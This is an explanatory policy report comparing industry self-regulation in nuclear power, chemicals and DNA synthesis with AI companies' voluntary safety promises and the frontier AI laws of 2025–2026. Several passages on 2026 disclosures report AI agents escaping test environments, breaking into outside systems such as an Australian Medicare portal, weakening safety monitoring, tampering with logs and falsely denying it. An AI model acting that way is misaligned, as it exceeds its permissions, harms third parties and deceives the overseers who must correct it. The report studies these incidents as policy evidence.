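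Beyond these penalties is the threat of a shutdown by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which no village had. Rees calls the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO had twice chosen to reveal its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

INPO privately criticized the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the problems continued. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board how badly management had failed, and top executives left. Peer pressure helped change the company, but only after the regulator had acted.

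The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to this decline. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* emphasizes that the accident also led to more regulation and stricter enforcement. Both INPO and the NRC missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

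The operators also had less reason to cut corners than most companies. King and Lenox note that there were few of them and that government regulation limited competition. A utility with a local monopoly did not lose customers to a less careful rival, and it could share safety lessons without helping a competitor.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a similar motive to govern itself but built a much weaker system. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and few people distinguished one company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, made a program called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

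The program had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices without setting performance targets. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify an amount, so a company could in theory comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed themselves once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this leniency, since it often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

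King and Lenox tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used the reports of toxic chemical releases that federal law requires from American factories, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and measured how far each plant's releases were above or below that level.

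Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the program began, and they then improved more slowly than nonmembers. The slower improvement is less certain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. But they found no sign that membership helped. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but it was nonmembers whose improvement sped up after 1990.

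King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. A polluting firm could join, benefit from the program's good name and change little. They also point out that a chemical company's pollution mostly harms other people, whereas a fishing community that overfishes runs out of fish. The chemical companies did share a reputation, but an association can protect a reputation by influencing public opinion instead of fixing the problem.

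The study measured routine pollution because serious accidents were too rare to reveal much about individual firms. The economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later studied accidents and reached a much more favorable result. They estimated that participation in Responsible Care made accidents about two-thirds less likely. If both findings are right, one explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and kills its own workers, so managers want to learn how to prevent one. Voluntary programs may work better when the harm would also fall on the company.

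The association eventually toughened the program. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative who said that a modern management system had replaced the codes and that a new security program included outside verification. The association later required its members to be certified by outside auditors. King reports in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that more successful programs often use outside checks but also rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, which makes it difficult to credit certification alone. In Responsible Care, new security measures arrived at about the same time as certification, and emissions were already falling.

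An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives clearer evidence on auditors, and it shows that an outside certificate is much less reliable when the company can choose a lenient auditor. The law there required many factories to have their pollution audited, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors routinely reported that dirty plants met the standard. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

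### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order DNA from a company by submitting its genetic sequence. If the company screens the order, software compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff check that the customer is legitimate. Companies began screening without being legally required to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the years after 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

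Concern grew after 2006, when a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly checking the buyer. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes how leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to agree on common procedures, so that a customer one member turned away could not simply go to another. Members attest to their own compliance. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010.

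The consortium has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity, an impressive share for a voluntary scheme. But capacity is the wrong measure of protection, because an attacker needs only one company that does not screen. If 80% of companies screened perfectly, someone who tried five at random would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of finding at least one that did not. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal of having more than 80% of companies screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want to keep attackers from finding out which companies might let an order through.

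Screening can also fail at companies that do it. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 providers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. No attack with mail-order DNA is known, but that may be because few people have tried.

Many of the companies now want a law. An open letter that FAI co-organized, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), called on Congress in June to make screening compulsory. Its signatories included leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Firms that pay for screening have to compete with firms that don't. Self-interest may also play a part. Mehta and Hopkins warn that big companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones and might benefit from strict rules.

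Governments have moved partway toward making screening compulsory. A 2024 American framework told recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screened orders, but it relied mainly on the suppliers' own word, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The White House replaced it on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must now screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

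The policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories or individuals, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also change the policy. Bipartisan bills are before both houses of Congress, and NTI wants legislators to merge them into one law covering every supplier.

Britain's October 2024 guidance recommends that companies screen but does not require it. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a law, but none has passed yet. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening throughout the EU, with penalties of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. They also argue that American rules could influence companies abroad, because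 American buyers make up 30% to 40% of the market.

### How AI compares

| | Who had to follow the rules | Who checked | Penalty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | At first, scientists who chose to; from 1976, laboratories with NIH funding | University committees and the NIH | Loss of funding | No known disaster, but the danger proved smaller than feared |
| INPO, from 1979 | Every US nuclear operator | INPO teams; the NRC separately | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, possible NRC shutdown | Large safety gains, alongside stricter regulation |
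| Responsible Care, 1989 to about 2002 | Members of the trade association | Each company itself | Expulsion, which the association never used | No sign of less pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| DNA screening before mandatory rules | Companies that chose to screen | Mostly each company itself | Few consequences | Most large companies screened; gaps among small ones |

Frontier AI has one of INPO's main advantages, a small number of leading companies. Trout adds that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the reputation of the whole industry. That gives developers a reason to police one another, but each also has a reason to leave the effort to the rest, because they would all share the damage. They also compete far more directly than the nuclear utilities did.

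Membership is a bigger problem for AI. INPO has always known whom to inspect because nobody can run an American reactor without a license. Companies don't need one to develop frontier AI, and newcomers can catch up within months. Rapid change also gives AI companies less reason to cooperate than Ostrom's villagers had, since a villager who cheated had to live with the neighbors for decades. An AI company that expects the leading companies to change within two years has less to gain from their long-term goodwill.

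Developers of closed models are in a similar position to DNA companies. Every request passes through their servers, so they can refuse it, keep a record and ban the customer. They have no such control over a downloaded model. The nearest equivalent in biology is the benchtop synthesizer, a machine that prints DNA in the buyer's laboratory. The new American policy requires these machines to refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorized, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions. A developer could build a similar check into software that runs an open-weight model, but users could switch to other software.

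International rivalry makes agreement harder but not impossible. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded a worldwide association to review one another's plants. BGI, one of China's largest DNA makers, belongs to the gene synthesis consortium although China has no national screening rules. But these companies agreed only to prevent accidents and refuse suspicious customers, which didn't require giving up a lead over a rival country. AI developers in different countries would probably find it easier to agree to report dangerous incidents than to agree to slow down.

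Monitoring depends on outsiders having good information. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because the law required factories to publish their emissions. They suspect that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can investigate a company and make sure it is penalized. AI companies have begun to let evaluators in, but the evaluators cannot fine a company or stop a release. The US government forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026, so it can act like Rees's gorilla, but it does not yet have anything like the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at each nuclear plant and can tell the regulator when to act.

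## Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises?

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden administration about their most advanced AI models. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and one another, guard the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognize AI-generated images and audio, report publicly on what their major new models can and cannot do, study social risks such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems like climate change.

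According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies intended to keep these promises until binding rules on much the same issues took effect. The administration announced the promises in a fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, along with plans for bipartisan legislation and an executive order that would build on them. President Biden issued the order that October. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but nobody revoked the promises. Congress never passed the legislation.

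Some of the promises are hard to break. Those that mention particular models cover only models more powerful than the best one the company has already made. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Under this wording, OpenAI probably kept its promise. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes a larger gap, which is that the companies did not specify how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could find something alarming in its tests, release the model anyway and still keep its promise.

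### Scoring 16 companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the promises' own wording. They scored each signatory 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 were enough to show that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they were not. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

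The average score was 53%, or about 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. The Forum might help its members keep their promises, or the companies most involved in frontier AI might just be more likely both to join it and to publish the most about their models.

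The companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This promise had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Together the 16 companies met 8 of a possible 48 indicators, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI accounted for all eight. This promise is one of the most important for the weapons case, because a developer has no more control over a stolen model than over an open-weight one.

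A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only the promise about public reports required companies to publish anything, and security teams have good reason not to describe their defenses. Some signatories hardly develop models and have few weights to guard. Apple also had only five months to act.

The scores could also be too generous, because the companies wrote all the evidence. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team researching how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much, and by then OpenAI had disbanded it. A study that relies on company documents could give OpenAI credit for the pledge and miss Fortune's report.

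The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. Many software companies, for example, paid outsiders to report flaws before making the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making such promises, companies publish what they did about each one and whether they would have done it anyway. They also want future promises to be more precise and suited to each company's line of business.

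### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul led by Britain and South Korea, companies made promises that are easier to check. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute recounts that 20 organizations agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would define in advance the thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

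The deadline seems to have prompted many companies to act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the summit opened. That timing is hard to explain without the promise, so it is better evidence than the White House scores that a voluntary code can change behavior. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, but its list did not include Mistral of France or Zhipu of China, which had both signed in Seoul. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft on time and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. No company faced a formal penalty for being late.

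A company can also publish a framework that rarely requires it to do anything. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objects that it is unclear whether a model would count if a rival's model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same. A model also has to provide every ability the attack requires, so one that helped with a single step would fall below the threshold, even if that step was the one holding the attacker back.

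Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety report on it about three weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises through the delay. Google, which had described the March release as experimental, replied that it was keeping them.

### Promises that companies later changed

Companies have rewritten their frameworks several times, often because of competition. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

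Anthropic built its 2023 policy around a promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company also promised regular risk reports.

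This is some of the strongest evidence that competition weakens self-governance. Anthropic has done as much as any developer to promote safety frameworks, yet it decided that keeping the most demanding part of its own would put it at too great a disadvantage. The change is also hard to reconcile with the promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot control. Kaplan's reasoning is still reasonable, because if a pause by one company would only hand the lead to a less careful one, keeping the promise could make everyone less safe. Dropping the pledge also did not end Anthropic's restraint, since it withheld Mythos Preview from general release two months later.

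Other revisions were narrower. In May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic stopped requiring its security measures to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the model weights. The 2023 promise on weights had specifically included insider threats. Anthropic may have been right that few companies could stop such employees, but it lowered the requirement just before it had to meet it.

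Revisions can also make a framework stricter. In September 2025, Google added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks that April, preferring to address it through its rules for users and for how its models should behave. Both companies had defensible reasons, but their changes had opposite effects on how much their frameworks protect against chatbots that mislead voters.

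### What companies disclosed in 2026

By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed serious failures to contain their AI agents, according to LawAI, a research institute. The British government's AI Security Institute had also disclosed such failures, which suggests that the problem is partly technical and not only the result of commercial haste. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organizations' systems without permission.

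OpenAI has published embarrassing information about its own agents. By October 16 it had published 19 cases of misbehavior, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. On October 20 it described two more recent cases. ABC News reported that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

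In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, but the Australian government did not find out until September. The case did OpenAI more political damage than any other outside the United States. According to Information Age, the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". How bad the delay was depends partly on when OpenAI discovered the breach. But even a minor intrusion can leave a weakness open, and the portal's operators could not look for one until they knew about the breach.

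It is unclear whether the delay broke a promise. In 2023 OpenAI agreed to "work toward" sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. It did not agree to a deadline, or specifically to warn the victims of an accident.

A legal duty to report may not have been enough either. The EU already requires makers of frontier models to report incidents, but it is uncertain which ones the duty covers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a separate incident in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code, and has not said whether it reported the Australian breach to the EU's AI Office.

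Voluntary disclosure also leaves out what a company would rather not discuss. In late September the *New York Times* reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff worries about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face. Duball adds in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that executives had pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Outsiders may have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers or a court to learn why managers accepted a risk, and not just how the software failed.

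The number of incidents a company discloses is a poor measure of its safety, because a company that searches its logs carefully and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. If disclosure drives away customers and recruits, even a well-meaning company has a reason to search less carefully. A rule requiring every developer to search and report in the same way would remove that disadvantage.

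### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Some reports, including Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), call the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is one page long, not counting the signatures.

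The companies agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits. They left most of the details to each company, as the last column of this table shows.

| Layer | What the company promises | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and keep them from hacking other systems | How much danger is too much |
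| Internal checking team | Make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | How large and how independent the team is |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls work | Whom to hire, and how much the public may read |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure someone fixes any problems | When a problem is serious enough to stop a release |

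If each of the four layers missed one problem in five, independently of the others, only one problem in 625 would get past all four (0.2^4 = 0.0016). But the checking team, the auditor and the board committee will get much of their information from records that the first layer produces. If a problem leaves no trace in those records, all four layers may miss it, and the share that gets through could be closer to one in five. METR reported in October that it had found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. An auditor who read only that system's records would probably have missed any problems in those gaps, so it matters whether auditors can test the controls themselves.

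Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and, as Rugaber and colleagues reported, planned to appoint an overseer and a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". He also told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, and that the Justice Department, FBI and CIA would catch people who misused them. Those agencies can investigate a plot before it succeeds, but they have no obvious way to stop a company from releasing a model with weak safeguards.

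Some important developers did not sign the accord, including Microsoft and Amazon, which both made the 2023 promises. No Chinese company signed it either. The companies that did not sign include the makers of the two leading models in Raschka's December comparison of open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best overall, and Amazon's Ergo was the best American model.

The accord's participants already disagree about what they agreed to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, celebrated the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei stressed that the accord is only a start. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used almost the same words as Amodei. The signatories set no date or condition for turning the four steps into law.

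Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Two weeks before the pact was signed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate. They called recent voluntary promises of transparency a step forward, but argued that these reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted the government to set the standards and require independent audits.

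### Evaluators inside the companies, and the Paris Call

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. This addresses the weakness in the third layer, because they can ask for data that the company had not thought to provide. METR challenged Anthropic's August risk report using figures from the private version, which shows how much unpublished material can matter.

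But these embedded evaluators work by invitation. Anthropic can redact their evidence, as it did with METR's, and no law prevents it from ending the arrangement. The evaluators can embarrass the company but cannot delay a release. They may also be lenient if they hope to be invited back, much as the auditors in Gujarat were when factories chose and paid them. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic is evidence against that worry, but other evaluators may be less independent.

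A shared testing body could stop AI companies from choosing lenient evaluators, if they all had to accept it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July, before the September arguments about slowing down.

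On November 9 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". If companies had sent such alerts in June, Australia might have learned of the Medicare breach sooner, depending on what the company considered serious. The signatories set no common limits on risk and no deadlines, whereas Seoul's promises produced a rush of frameworks because they included a date.

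### The case for promises

AI companies made voluntary promises years before comparable laws took effect. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, and California's requirement for large developers to publish one took effect in 2026. In between, companies tried out thresholds, red-teaming and risk reports, and legislators could see what was practical. California's law fits well with Wildeford's argument, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that such trials are crucial because they provide evidence that a rule will work and not backfire before it becomes compulsory.

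Wang and colleagues, who often gave companies low scores, still see advantages in voluntary commitments. Companies can try different ways of meeting the same goal, and can pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk. They can also follow one set of practices across countries with different legal systems. A company can correct a bad threshold in weeks, while a legislature may take years.

But a company can remove a good threshold just as quickly. Wildeford's argument also depends on someone seeing the results of the trial. Wang and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether most companies were protecting their weights, so legislators learned little from that promise about what works. The 2026 disclosures were more informative because they gave officials and researchers details of failures that might otherwise have stayed secret. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust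 in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, by a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, treats voluntary commitments as a useful beginning but argues that real security will need enforceable standards and independent oversight.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group in Washington, is more favorable to the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he considers it in many ways a positive step because it sets out a path toward a standard the industry could use to regulate itself. A shared standard would be more useful than six separate policies because it would let outsiders compare companies on the same terms. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop best practices. A company that met the standard would be less exposed to competition from a rival that saved money by doing less, at least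 if the rival had signed too.

Londoño does not think the accord settles how to govern frontier AI, and raised two related problems in other pieces, one of which is secrecy. In August, after reports that the White House would not publish its framework for voluntary testing of new models, *Cato's Londoño* (2026) argued that an unpublished framework would not reassure anyone. The text of the accord is public, but the same objection would apply to its audits if companies kept the results private.

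A voluntary accord also cannot replace the differing laws that states are passing. Londoño (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry, but only if it is a single statute that overrides state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. ARI's coalition instead wants Congress to set a minimum that states can add to. So a defender of the accord and some of the strongest critics of self-governance both see a role for federal law, but disagree about whether it should limit the states. After the White House meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that agreement in Congress had been "elusive".

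## What can mandatory regulation add, and how can it fail?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have. These laws can bind Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the September accord, as well as the companies that did. They can require a company to disclose information it would rather keep private, and penalize it for false statements about safety. A law can also let officials stop a release, though of these four only the EU's does.

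### Four laws for frontier models

California enacted the first of three state laws on frontier AI when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025). The law took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that summer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, and Illinois followed in July with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their most advanced models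 in these states as well as in the rest of the country.

The EU AI Act sets special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act's definition of systemic risk is broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk, and could in principle cover a slow loss of trust in recordings.

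| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add others |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | Every provider of such a model |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; send officials summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus a filing every two years | Same, plus a yearly filing and a yearly outside audit | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft |
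| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
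| Can officials stop a model as unsafe? | No | No | No | Yes, once it is on the market |

Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the European market in August 2025 into compliance. All three state laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts lives in immediate danger.

New York and Illinois have a rule that looks like licensing. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and officials have no power under the act to reject it because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. According to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI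 safety act*, earlier proposals in California would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems, but SB 53 included neither.

In the EU, too, a company can release a model without a licence. But the European Commission can test the model itself, and under Article 93 of the AI Act it can tell the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses faces a fine. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026.

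### What the state laws enforce

The state laws mostly make companies follow rules they have written for themselves. A large developer has to publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the developer does not follow it, which is a real change from the voluntary promises.

A company can still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. The laws set no standard for the explanation. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, and nothing in the law prevented this. The laws may also discourage ambitious promises, because the more a company promises, the more the attorney general can enforce against it.

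California's fines are also small. Suppose a company would lose $20 million in sales by delaying a release to follow its framework, and a violation has a 50% chance of being discovered. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the expected fine for one violation is at most $500,000. If the company has $10 billion in yearly revenue and breaks an EU duty, the maximum fine is $300 million, so the expected fine could be as high as $150 million. Only the expected European fine exceeds the lost sales, though a company might still obey California's law to protect its reputation or because one bad decision could count as several violations.

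The state laws' main strength is disclosure. Large developers must tell officials about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which the public may not know exist. This matters more as companies keep their strongest models to themselves. California and Illinois also protect employees who report serious dangers, so officials do not have to rely entirely on what managers choose to tell them.

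The laws probably would not have produced earlier warnings in 2026. They define a "critical safety incident" mainly as one in which somebody dies or is injured, or a catastrophe occurs. Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the breach of Australia's Medicare portal is known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI probably did not have to report either to California on those grounds. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs during the Hugging Face attack might have met that definition, but OpenAI could reasonably have argued otherwise. While considering the bill, the California Legislature had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. As a result, officials may receive few reports of the near misses they could learn most from.

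Illinois goes furthest in checking what companies report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that auditors have access to unredacted documents, have no financial interest in the company, and not be paid according to what they find. These rules remove some of the pressure that made auditors in Gujarat lenient, but the company still chooses its auditor and can hire a different one the next year. The audit checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a framework that was too weak. State officials receive a redacted report, so they may know less about the company than the auditor does.

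### Two models offline for 19 days

The most forceful American intervention of 2026 came from the executive branch rather than from any of these laws. In June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Then, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice.

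The withdrawal shows how quickly a government can act when it already has the legal power. By contrast, the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in the summer of 2025, will not take effect until January 2027. If Mythos 5 or Fable 5 had been about to help someone do enormous damage, 19 days might have been long enough to fix a safeguard.

It also shows the problems with using such a power without published rules. A company that does not know the standard cannot tell what to fix, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped something dangerous or made a mistake. Officials could also use the power against a company for political reasons, which would be hard to prove. The voluntary side of the system was also unclear. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government would not disclose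 how its testing worked. The limits on GPT-5.6 were voluntary only in a narrow sense, because it is difficult to refuse a request from officials who can take a product offline.

In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) complain that political and industry leaders have switched back and forth between promoting AI, leaving safety to the industry and demanding strict approval before release. They want Congress to settle the matter by statute. A statute could specify which dangers justify a withdrawal, who has to prove them and how a company can appeal. Passing it would take longer than issuing an export order, but officials could then act quickly under it.

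### The case for binding rules

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has argued for binding AI rules since well before the events of 2026. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, which he wrote with Blair Levin in 2024, calls for enforceable safety standards that apply to everyone, because without them some companies will skimp on safety and leave the rest of society to bear the harm. By September 2026, he was arguing in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI companies need to make decisions with the public interest in mind.

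The earlier example of a company that can lose $1 trillion shows why a uniform rule helps. When each dollar of safety spending also lost the company $4 in sales to less careful rivals, it accepted a 0.5% risk of an accident. If every rival has to take the same precautions, most of those lost sales disappear and the company accepts a risk closer to 0.1%. Fair competition alone would not reduce the risk to 0.01%, the level that would be best for society in the $10 trillion case, because the company still cannot lose more than it owns. A regulator would have to know which extra precautions were needed and require them directly.

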